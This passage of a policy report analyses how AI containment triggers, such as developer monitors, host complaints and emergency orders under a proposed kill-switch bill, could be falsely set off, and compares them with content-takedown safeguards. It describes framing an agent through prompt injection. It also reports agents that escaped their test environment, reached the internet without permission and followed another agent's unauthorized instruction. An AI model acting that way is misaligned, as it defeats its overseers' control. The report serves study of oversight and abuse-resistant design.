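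The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to shut the system down, and they would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a draft dated ten days before the bill's introduction, lists four kinds of covered incident:

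- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

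Loss-of-control scenarios include an AI system changing its own safety restrictions without permission or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". But a loss-of-control scenario doesn't require actual harm, and the definition doesn't depend on why the system pursued the wrong goal. An agent that followed instructions a prankster had hidden in a web page would be pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. As written, the sabotage clause also doesn't specify who must commit the sabotage, so a human who interfered with a shutdown instruction might create a covered incident involving an innocent system.

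The bill's definitions exclude red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that this may exclude the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test of an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the breach wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so it is unclear whether the breach is covered.

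Companies would also have to be able to suspend any "account, user, or use pattern" that they or the Secretary of Homeland Security identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, or just of a violation of the law or the terms of service. A use pattern might be thousands of automated requests that look for software flaws. Suspending everyone who sends such requests would stop some criminals, but also security firms testing their clients' systems. An attacker who copied a competitor's use pattern while doing something harmful might get both the attacker and the competitor suspended.

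Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident had occurred, not just that one might occur. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill sets no standard of proof and doesn't require the Secretary to hear the company first. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

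The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Customers would get notice where practicable, but the bill gives them no right to petition.

Under the DMCA, the host restores the material within 14 business days of a counter-notice unless the complainant sues. Under H.R. 9917, the company would have to go to court, because the government could keep a system off by doing nothing. The bill would be faster in one respect, since the company would know its position about a week after the order. A shutdown would also be much harder to start than a copyright takedown, because only a member of the president's cabinet could order one, whereas a stranger can start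 a takedown with a web form.

### Response plans that begin after detection

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) proposes a plan for catastrophes in which humans could regain control of AI systems only by accepting extreme losses. It separates accidental loss of control from adversarial cases, in which an AI intentionally works against human control.

An accident might involve many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, as in a stock market flash crash. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for these cases, like the rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. The breakers would separate the systems, give people time to investigate and then reset quickly. Against an adversarial AI, officials would instead escalate step by step, and each harsher measure would need approval from someone more senior. Officials would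 keep each measure in place until they had verified that it was safe to lift.

Under this division, someone who made normal activity look like a runaway accident could set off a circuit breaker without having to fool a person, though the interruption would probably be short. Someone who made an innocent system look like it was scheming would have to fool the people who authorize containment, but that containment could last much longer. Gruetzemacher says that distinguishing accidents from scheming during detection is very important, but doesn't explain how to do it.

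The framework has three levels of severity. The lowest affects at most one data center. The next can shut down groups of computers or parts of a network, and the highest can cut off electricity. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for the highest level because a false positive would be so damaging, although he allows exceptions in extreme circumstances.

Gruetzemacher also suggests that officials take a measure only when the damage from the AI is roughly as great as the damage the measure might do. By the cost rule for takedowns, if wrongly acting and wrongly waiting are equally harmful, officials should act only when the alarm is more than 50% likely to be true. That is far above the imaginary web host's 1% threshold because he counts the harm to everybody.

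One of his recommendations could make deliberate abuse easier. He wants a compromised circuit breaker to disconnect the system by default, so that a rogue AI can't disable the breaker and keep running. But an attacker who wanted an outage could then attack the breaker itself, without needing to frame anyone.

The framework does not cover detection and verification, the steps at which an attacker would make a legitimate system appear rogue. Gruetzemacher writes that the response should work even if detection and verification work poorly, but such a response would work just as well against a legitimate system misidentified as rogue.

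In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs of loss of control and no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. Detection depended on AI developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. OpenAI has since set a threshold for itself, but that doesn't determine when a government or a cloud provider should act.

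### Forging a record or provoking an agent

Someone could frame an AI agent by forging evidence that it misbehaved, for example by altering its log or sending traffic in its name. An accurate record kept elsewhere could clear the agent.

A framer could also provoke a real agent into misbehaving, for example by planting instructions in material the agent reads (prompt injection). The record of the misbehavior would then be accurate, and stopping the agent would often be right. But it would be a mistake to blame the operator or shut down other agents that had not misbehaved.

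The agents in the Hugging Face incident did misbehave, and nobody framed them, but the incident showed how suggestible agents can be. OpenAI found that the agents didn't consistently distrust goals they received from one another. One agent held back from an action it recognized as unauthorized, then went ahead after another agent told it to. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

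OpenAI's reports on the incident, the two response studies and the vendors' documentation describe no case in which anyone deliberately framed an AI system to trigger containment. Any judgment of how easily someone could do so is therefore an inference from how the triggers work and how people have abused older systems.

Complaints to hosts look like the easiest trigger to abuse, and an official's order looks like the hardest. The table applies the five tests for how exploitable a takedown system is.

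| Test | Developer's monitor | Complaint to a host | Network identity | Official's order under H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can set it off? | There is no complaint form, but outsiders can write text that agents read | Anyone | Anyone who can forge a name or steal a credential | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What proof does it need? | The agent's reasoning and actions | Sometimes just a traffic log | A name, an address or a login token | The bill doesn't specify |
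| Does action come before review? | Yes for some Astra customers; OpenAI's own staff get 30 minutes | Depends on the host | Often on websites; never with MuleSoft | No |
| How long does restoration take? | Moments to weeks | Depends on whether the host reads the reply | Seconds with MuleSoft, once a person decides | Up to a week for an answer, and longer in court |
| What does a liar risk? | Little, if the text is anonymous | Little | Little for a false name, more for theft | Prosecution for lying to federal officials |

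### The developer's monitor

Only an insider or someone who had already broken into OpenAI could forge the records of an agent there, and a person with that much access could do worse things than pause an experiment. An outsider would also have difficulty provoking an agent, because OpenAI has cut many of its research systems off from the internet. They would have to get text into the material that the agents use in training or testing.

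A false alarm would mainly harm OpenAI's own research. The company is building tools that can halt all evaluations of a certain kind or all those using a certain type of agent, so one convincing alarm could stop many harmless runs. Staff would investigate immediately and could see what the agent had read, so they would probably find the error within hours or days. Restarting might take longer. After the real breach in July, OpenAI didn't restart one large training run until 28 August, more than five weeks after it had traced the breach to its agents.

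Customers' agents are easier to reach. They read emails and web pages from strangers, so someone trying to frame an agent may only need to send it a message. OpenAI says Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Its monitor examines the agent's reasoning and actions, so planted text that the agent ignores shouldn't trigger it. A classifier could still mistake an agent's discussion of a planted instruction for a plan to follow it.

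This attack would usually interrupt one task for one customer. Someone using ChatGPT might see the problem at once and continue. A business that runs agents through the API would find that a task had stopped and might assume the cause was an ordinary monitoring error.

Ordinary mistakes could easily hide deliberate ones, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day and one of them is a severe violation. The monitor catches 90% of violations and wrongly stops one innocent task in 10,000, or about 100 a day. The share of stops that are justified is then

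$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 100} \approx 0.9\%$$

If a framer caused ten more stops, the daily total would rise from about 101 to 111, which could pass for normal variation. The framer's victims would look like the others the monitor had stopped by mistake.

A false stop might also affect a customer long after the task ends. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, but it doesn't say whether a stop by the misalignment monitor counts toward that assessment. If it does, planted text could cause Astra to refuse more of an innocent customer's cybersecurity requests.

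### Complaints to a host

Anyone can download an open model and run an agent on a rented server. The company that rents out the server usually can't see the agent's reasoning and may know only that someone has complained about its traffic. Someone trying to frame a legitimate agent as rogue would need little more than an email address to send a false complaint. In the attack on Tor, spoofed packets caused strangers' security software to send the complaints.

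Small operators and researchers would be the most likely victims. A large AI developer has staff who can call its cloud provider and explain, and the provider would be reluctant to disconnect a valuable customer. The owner of a single server would notice a suspension quickly but might struggle to get anyone to read an explanation.

Hosts would probably treat a complaint about a rogue AI today as ordinary abuse, such as scanning. Some would want a faster procedure, because a rogue agent could copy itself elsewhere while they waited for a reply. Hosts already act faster on phishing allegations than on trademark complaints. If they also acted faster on suspected rogue AI, people trying to frame a legitimate target would have a reason to allege it.

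Gruetzemacher's plan for more serious incidents includes shutting down groups of computers or whole cloud regions. If a host did that because of a false complaint, unrelated customers on the same machines would also lose service.

### Network identity

If a website blocked Anthropic's crawler because of an impostor, the crawler would lose access to that one site, but nothing at Anthropic would shut down. To cause a shutdown, whoever ran the impostor would need Anthropic or one of its hosts to believe the website's complaint.

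If Anthropic's crawler had never visited the site, Anthropic could confirm from its own logs within hours that the complaint was wrong. Convincing the site's operator might take longer, because the operator can't inspect those logs and may not trust Anthropic's word.

Business switches use stronger identification. MuleSoft's product identifies an agent from a verified login token, so someone trying to frame the agent would have to steal its credentials or break into the company's login system. A reviewer would then see harmful requests under the agent's real identity and would be right to cut it off. This would block both the thief and the legitimate agent everywhere the company had installed the switch. The company would probably notice quickly that the agent had stopped working, but might take much longer to discover the theft.

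The same product could also block legitimate agents by mistake. Each customer chooses which part of the token identifies an agent. If several agents have the same value for that part, quarantining one would presumably block them all.

### An official's determination

H.R. 9917 gives the public no way to request an emergency order. Someone seeking a false order would have to mislead the Secretary's advisers, plant false information in a company's incident report or deceive an intelligence agency. A foreign government might manage that, but an individual with a grudge who hires freelancers online almost certainly couldn't.

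Someone trying to frame an AI might do better by provoking an incident. If they tricked a widely used agent into doing something alarming, the Secretary could correctly determine that it had pursued an unintended goal. Orders must be proportionate, which should limit the response. Suspending one account would probably be enough, and shutting down the whole model would be hard to justify.

An official who disliked a company could misuse the bill against it even if nobody had framed the company, because the bill's definitions are broad and it sets no standard of proof. The Secretary would have to report the determination to Congress and defend the order if the company went to court, which should discourage the most blatant abuse. But the company could lose days of business before a judge ruled.

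A wrongful shutdown would affect every customer of one of the largest AI services, perhaps including hospitals and power companies. The bill directs the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability. The company's engineers might know within hours that the order was a mistake, but outsiders would find it harder to check because, under the bill, nonpublic information that companies submit is exempt from freedom of information laws.

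### Why takedown abuse may be a poor guide

The strongest objection to comparing containment with content takedowns is that an AI developer has its own evidence. A search engine that receives a copyright complaint has to judge between two web pages written by strangers, either of which could be backdated. A developer has a record of its agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, so a false accusation without supporting evidence should fail as soon as someone checks that record.

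Few people can report an AI as rogue. Google receives billions of removal requests a year through a process open to anyone, while OpenAI's alarms come from its own monitors. Somani and colleagues want governments to consider mandatory incident reports and protected channels for whistleblowers, which would add sources. But most of those reporters would work for AI companies, so investigators could find them far more easily than someone who files a removal request under an invented company's name.

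False alarms also hurt the developer that acts on them. OpenAI delays its own research whenever it pauses a run, whereas a web host loses almost nothing by removing an innocent page. So far, the known failure has been a slow response rather than a false alarm. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission, but the company didn't begin stopping the relevant evaluations until 19 July. Its current rule is partly a correction for that delay.

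An attacker may also gain less from stopping an agent than from hiding a news story, because the agent's owner can often run the task again. Some agents would still be tempting targets. If an agent watches a company's network for intruders, stopping it for an hour might give an attacker enough time to break in.

These objections work well against forged accusations but much less well against provoked misbehavior. The developer's record would show that the agent had misbehaved, and the framer could plant the instruction by emailing the agent, without being an authorized reporter. A careful investigator could find the planted instruction in the record, but under fully autonomous shutdown, nobody would read the record until after the agent had stopped.

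The objections also do little to protect people who run agents on rented servers. Their hosts take complaints from anyone, don't have the agents' records and lose very little by suspending a small customer. Hosts that receive false copyright notices are in much the same position in these respects.

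## Safeguards against false triggering

A host that receives a complaint about an AI agent or a web page can guard against lies at several points before it acts, and can limit the damage afterwards. Each safeguard also makes things harder for some people with genuine complaints.

### Identity and evidence

Verifying who is complaining stops impostors. For example, the person who posed as Investigate Europe would have had to show control of one of its email addresses. Verification doesn't stop people who lie under their own names, but it makes them easier to find and punish. YouTube goes further by reserving its strongest tools for approved users.

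Requiring complainants to identify themselves also burdens people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as someone reporting a violent former partner. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online services handle complaints about illegal content, offers a compromise. Complainants normally give a name and email address, except when they report child sexual abuse. According to *Automated Transparency* (2024), the target learns who complained only where strictly necessary. But complainants can still give a false name, since anyone can open an email account under one.

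An intermediary can also ask for evidence that is hard to fake. A dated copy in an independent web archive would expose a backdated blog post, a completed connection would rule out the spoofed packets used against Tor, and a signed request shows whose key an agent used. These checks don't help if an attacker has planted a real violation.

Honest victims may not have strong evidence. Someone whose intimate pictures appear online can't prove that they never agreed to publication, and a phishing victim may have only a screenshot.

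Stricter proof requirements would add to the obstacles users already face when they report content. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) found that all the platforms it examined made their reporting channels hard for users to reach. In a small test described by EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, researchers from the Latvian think tank Providus posed as ordinary users and sent 21 reports to Telegram, TikTok, YouTube and Facebook. They concluded that the DSA's complaint system still didn't work.

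### Reporter reputation

A platform can give more weight to people whose past reports were accurate. One simple method is Laplace's rule of succession. If *k* of someone's *n* past reports were true, the estimated chance that the next one is true is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

A newcomer's reliability score starts at 50% and reaches 99% after 98 reports, all true. If that person then lies and the platform catches it, the score only falls to 99/101, or 98%. An attacker could therefore build up a good record with easy, accurate reports and use it for one damaging lie. To prevent this, a platform would have to check the most damaging requests whatever the sender's score.

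The score is also only as accurate as the platform's knowledge of which reports were true. If the platform counts every removal as a correct report, a forgery that gets content removed raises the forger's score.

The DSA formalizes this safeguard by letting national regulators name organizations with expertise in illegal content as "trusted flaggers". Platforms must give their notices priority, which speeds up the decision but doesn't make removal automatic. According to Better Internet for Kids, the French trusted flagger Point de Contact sent 29,640 notices in 2025, and platforms removed 97% of the material overall and 99.88% of the child protection material. These high removal rates may reflect the group's accuracy, platforms' deference to it, or both.

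Trusted flaggers account for very few removals on the largest social networks. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles figures from eight platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Together, the platforms took about 3,500 actions after notices from trusted flaggers and 1.15 million after notices from everyone else, a ratio of roughly 1 to 330. YouTube reported 84 actions after trusted flaggers' notices and 418,761 after other notices. However, the data are unreliable. An EU database that should contain the same actions lists only one that followed a trusted flagger's notice to YouTube.

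Platforms still have to judge many complaints from strangers. A reputation-based system gives someone reporting abuse for the first time lower priority than organizations with long records. Victims may be able to ask a trusted flagger to report for them, which could also keep their names out of the complaint. But earlier research that Trujillo and colleagues cite found that trusted flaggers have limited resources.

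### Independent confirmation

As with mass reporting, a second complaint confirms the first only if the two are independent. Several networks complained about the same Tor relays, but one attacker had sent all the packets. A host could have got better confirmation by checking whether the relays had sent the traffic, much as AdGuard checked the complainant's story with archive.today.

Waiting for confirmation can hurt people, especially in phishing cases. If the host waits for a second person to report a fake bank website, that person may already have lost money.

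Platforms can test detection software before using it to enforce their rules. Meta (2025) says it first runs new tools in a mode that only logs the actions they would have taken, while human reviewers check the results against current posts and accounts. After launch, the company tracks how many users appeal and how many win. X has people individually review a sample of a new system's decisions. These tests should catch many accidental errors, but they are less useful against deliberate abuse, because attackers can study a detector only once it is running.

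An average error rate can also hide much higher rates in some languages. Meta reports that it reversed 4.1% of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram from the first half of 2025. For ordinary Facebook content, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Meta treats the reversal rate as a rough guide to accuracy, although some reversals don't correct errors and many errors are never reversed.

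### Smaller actions and earlier warnings

People who file false reports gain less if the intermediary takes the smallest action that would stop the alleged harm, preferably one it can undo. For example, a host can remove one page instead of disconnecting the whole website, and a social network can suspend someone's advertising without closing their account.

Meta both closes accounts and imposes narrower restrictions, such as blocking an advertising account. In the first half of 2025, Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU, nearly all under its account integrity rules, which cover fake accounts. Users filed 3.8 million appeals, and Meta restored 861,537 accounts. Those users had lost every Facebook service while they waited. Meta also imposed 4.7 million narrower restrictions across Facebook and Instagram. It reversed 75,490 of these after 122,703 appeals, so the appealed decisions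 were often wrong too, but the users could still talk to their friends while they waited.

The smallest action may do too little for an honest victim. Deleting one abusive post leaves a harasser free to write another, and deleting one phishing page leaves a criminal's domain running.

A warning gives an innocent target time to answer. A message to Mara, for example, might have saved her kettle review. X says it promptly sends users a copy of any legal request to withhold their posts, unless the law forbids it.

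The DSA requires a host to explain a restriction when it imposes one, but not to warn the target beforehand. The explanation tells the target what the accusation is, so they can answer it. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the host must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, how to challenge the decision and whether it used automation.

Advance warnings can also do harm, because they give a scammer the chance to move to another domain, or an abusive former partner the chance to save copies or retaliate. In such cases, the intermediary should act without warning and explain its decision at the same time.

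Platforms also need to tell complainants what they decided. KPMG, an accounting firm, compared DSA audit reports for 2024–25 and found that auditors gave a negative opinion in 43% of them on the duty to notify people of decisions promptly and tell them how to seek redress. Platforms owe that duty to the person who complained, so when they fail to meet it, honest victims may not know whether to wait or try something else.

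### Fast and slow restoration

Quick restoration reduces the damage from every kind of false complaint, including those that fool a reviewer at first. Meta says it decides half of users' appeals over their own content and accounts on Facebook and Instagram within 0.9 hours. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 2.25 million appeals against removals of ordinary content and restored 786,034 items, about 35%.

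The number of items Facebook restored was about 46% of the number users appealed in the category for child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity, and 94% in the category for cybersecurity. These are approximate success rates because some of the restored items came from earlier appeals. They also don't show how many removals began with a deliberately false accusation. But someone choosing a false accusation would presumably prefer a category in which Meta often makes mistakes.

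EU users whose appeals fail by mistake can go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which accepts disputes over removed posts and suspended accounts, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that more than three-quarters of the Centre's early decisions went against the platforms. Some did so because the Centre rules for the user when a platform doesn't supply the disputed content. This rule is useful because it stops a platform from winning by withholding the evidence.

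However, winning a dispute may not change anything. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers January to June 2025, reports that outside bodies ruled at least partly against the company 66 times and that it implemented none of those rulings. The median time to reach a ruling was 92 days for Google Maps and 151 for YouTube. Many other disputes ended without a ruling, and Google may have restored the material in some of them.

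Restoring material quickly can also hurt genuine victims. If a harasser appeals and claims that an intimate picture was consensual, restoring it by default would repeat the abuse. A person should review that appeal before the platform restores the picture.

### Penalties and Article 23

Under section 512(f), the victim of a knowingly false copyright notice has to find and sue the sender. Article 23 of the DSA instead makes platforms responsible for acting against abuse. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), platforms should stop processing notices and appeals from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. Platforms must warn the person first, and the suspension must be temporary.

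The wording protects honest people who misunderstand the law once or twice. Trujillo and colleagues note that the DSA often asks users to classify illegal content without any legal training, so mistakes are likely. But the wording also protects someone who lies only once, or who uses forged evidence to make a complaint look well founded. Someone suspended for lying can also return under another name.

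Platforms have to publish how many users they suspend for misuse, according to the European Commission. Google received about 1.69 million notices in the first half of 2025 and suspended 67 users for unfounded ones, or about one user for every 25,000 notices. Google typically warns the person in writing, then closes their requests unread for up to six months. The person can appeal by letter.

The low number could mean that few people abuse the system or that Google seldom catches them. Figures for Google Maps give some reason to suspect the second. Maps received 930,825 notices alleging defamation, and Google processed 616,632 Maps notices of all kinds without human involvement. Google took 919,363 actions on Maps because it considered the content illegal. One notice can lead to several actions, so these figures don't show what share of notices succeeded, and many of the notices may have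 been justified. But businesses have a motive to call a bad review defamatory, and software can't easily tell whether a customer got food poisoning.

Under Article 23, Google suspended 40,355 users from filing appeals on Google Shopping, about 600 times as many as it suspended for false notices. Sellers may have submitted the same hopeless appeal repeatedly, which would make the comparison somewhat unfair. Still, Google reversed about 1.33 million Shopping decisions on appeal and upheld 490,000. YouTube doesn't restrict users' right to appeal.

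### The 48-hour rule

Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove, within 48 hours of a valid request, intimate images published without the subject's consent and any known identical copies. The Act applies to websites, apps and services that host users' material, and platforms that fail to comply face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

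Supporters want fast removal because strangers can copy an image for as long as it stays up, and because an extortionist's threat works better if victims can't get the image removed quickly. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against platforms, said the law would give people, especially children, recourse against "digital exploitation and extortion" (FTC, 2026).

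Critics expect people to use the same process against lawful material. Before Congress passed the law, EFF warned that the bill lacked safeguards against bad-faith requests and that its deadline would push platforms to remove material without checking it. The law's text supports that concern. A request needs a signature, contact details and a statement of good faith. The law doesn't provide a counter-notice process for the person who posted the image, and it sets no specific penalty for a false request. It also protects a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

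If a platform expects to pay $53,088 for wrongly keeping an image and puts the cost of wrongly removing it at $500, the threshold from the start of this report gives it an incentive to remove the image once the chance that the request is valid exceeds about 1%. The real threshold should be higher, because the FTC won't discover and punish every failure.

Forty-eight hours is enough time for someone to look at the picture, and a reviewer could reject a request against an ordinary news photo in seconds. Intimate images are harder to judge because the reviewer can't tell by looking whether the subject agreed to publication. An impostor could get a consenting performer's lawful work removed. Requiring identity documents from every complainant would protect performers, but it would also make reporting harder for frightened victims.

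| | US copyright law (section 512) | EU Digital Services Act | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for removal | "Expeditiously" | No fixed number of hours | 48 hours |
| Notice to the target | Required for hosted material | Explanation required | Not required |
| Route to restoration | Counter-notice, then 10 to 14 business days | Internal appeal, outside body or court | None specified |
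| Consequence of a false complaint | Damages, if the target sues and proves a knowing lie | Suspension for frequent, manifestly unfounded notices | None specified |

So far, the FTC has concentrated on platforms that do too little. It sent warning letters to at least 15 companies before the deadline, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the agency then warned 12 "nudify" websites to comply. In its guidance, the FTC suggests that platforms give every request a number so that victims can track it.

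The FTC's complaint website accepts reports about platforms that ignored a valid request or have no removal process. The FTC's announcement doesn't mention complaints from people whose lawful images were removed, so the agency's data may show little about abuse of the removal process. There seems to be no public count of false requests yet, and the critics' prediction remains untested.

Congress may extend this approach. In June 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would let people report AI-generated deepfakes for removal, despite some senators' free-speech concerns, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

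### Speed against error

An intermediary with a worrying complaint can act at once or review the complaint first. The better choice depends on five quantities:

- *q*, the share of alarms that are real
- *h*, the harm a real attack does each hour
- *d*, the number of hours a review takes
- *c*, what an innocent party loses each hour offline
- *r*, the number of hours until an innocent party is back online

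If the intermediary waits, real attacks continue during the review, at an average cost of *q* × *h* × *d* per alarm. If it acts at once, innocent parties pay an average of (1 − *q*) × *c* × *r*. Acting at once is better when

$$q \times h \times d > (1-q) \times c \times r$$

The three examples below use invented numbers, with *h* = 10, *d* = 1 and *c* = 1. The model assumes that the review is always correct.

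| Share of real alarms (*q*) | Hours to restoration (*r*) | Cost of reviewing first | Cost of acting at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | Act at once |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | Review first |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | Act at once |

Faster restoration reverses the answer when only a fifth of alarms are real. Rearranging the inequality gives the share of real alarms above which immediate action is better:

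$$q > \frac{c \times r}{h \times d + c \times r}$$

With these numbers, the threshold is 9% if restoration takes one hour, 33% if it takes five hours, and 97% if it takes two weeks, as it can after a copyright counter-notice.

If the intermediary restores innocent parties as soon as the review ends, *r* equals *d* and they cancel out. The length of the review then affects how much people lose, but not which choice is better.

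The rule includes everyone's losses, not just the host's, so Mara's host might not follow it. The model also uses a constant rate of harm, but an intimate image may spread fastest in its first hours.

Review cannot be assumed perfect, because forged evidence may fool the reviewer and leave the innocent party offline indefinitely. The share of alarms that are real can also fall once liars learn that an intermediary acts immediately. Quick restoration helps here too, because liars gain less from hiding a page for an hour than for two weeks.

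### Pausing an AI system

The same reasoning favors pausing a suspect AI agent over deleting it or banning its operator. A host could cut the agent's internet access, stop it and save its memory, files and unfinished work. If the alarm was false, the agent could resume where it stopped. Deletion could permanently destroy work, and a lasting ban makes *r* very long.

Saving the agent's state also preserves evidence, such as a planted instruction that could clear its operator.

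The host might impose an even narrower pause that leaves the agent running but stops it from sending messages or spending money, much as H.R. 9917 would require the government to keep its orders proportionate. Developers could also follow Meta's practice and run a new containment detector in log-only mode to count false alarms before letting it stop anything. They would need another way to catch real violations during the test.

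A reversible pause can still do irreversible harm if people depend on the agent. If an innocent agent helps dispatch ambulances, the host can restart the software exactly as it was, but that won't help a patient whose ambulance came late. Suppose *c* is therefore 100 instead of 1, while *h* is 10 and both review and restoration take an hour. Immediate action is then better only if more than 91% of alarms are real.

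Saved work can also go stale. An agent that stops halfway through a bank transfer may leave the two accounts inconsistent, and one that trades shares may resume with outdated prices. The host may need to let the agent finish its current operation before pausing it, or check its work before restarting it.

Short pauses can add up. An attacker who triggers a one-hour pause every hour keeps the agent shut down, even if the host handles each alarm perfectly. After a false alarm, the host could require stronger evidence before acting on another of the same kind, but it might then mistake a real attack for a repeat of the false alarm.

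Exempting critical services from automatic containment would protect them from these attacks, but would also leave a rogue agent running where it could do the most damage. Having a person or a simpler program ready to take over would be safer. If this backup cut the loss in the ambulance example from 100 an hour to 5, immediate action would be better once more than a third of alarms were real. The operator would have to pay for the backup and test it before an alarm, which a hospital might manage more easily than a volunteer ambulance service.
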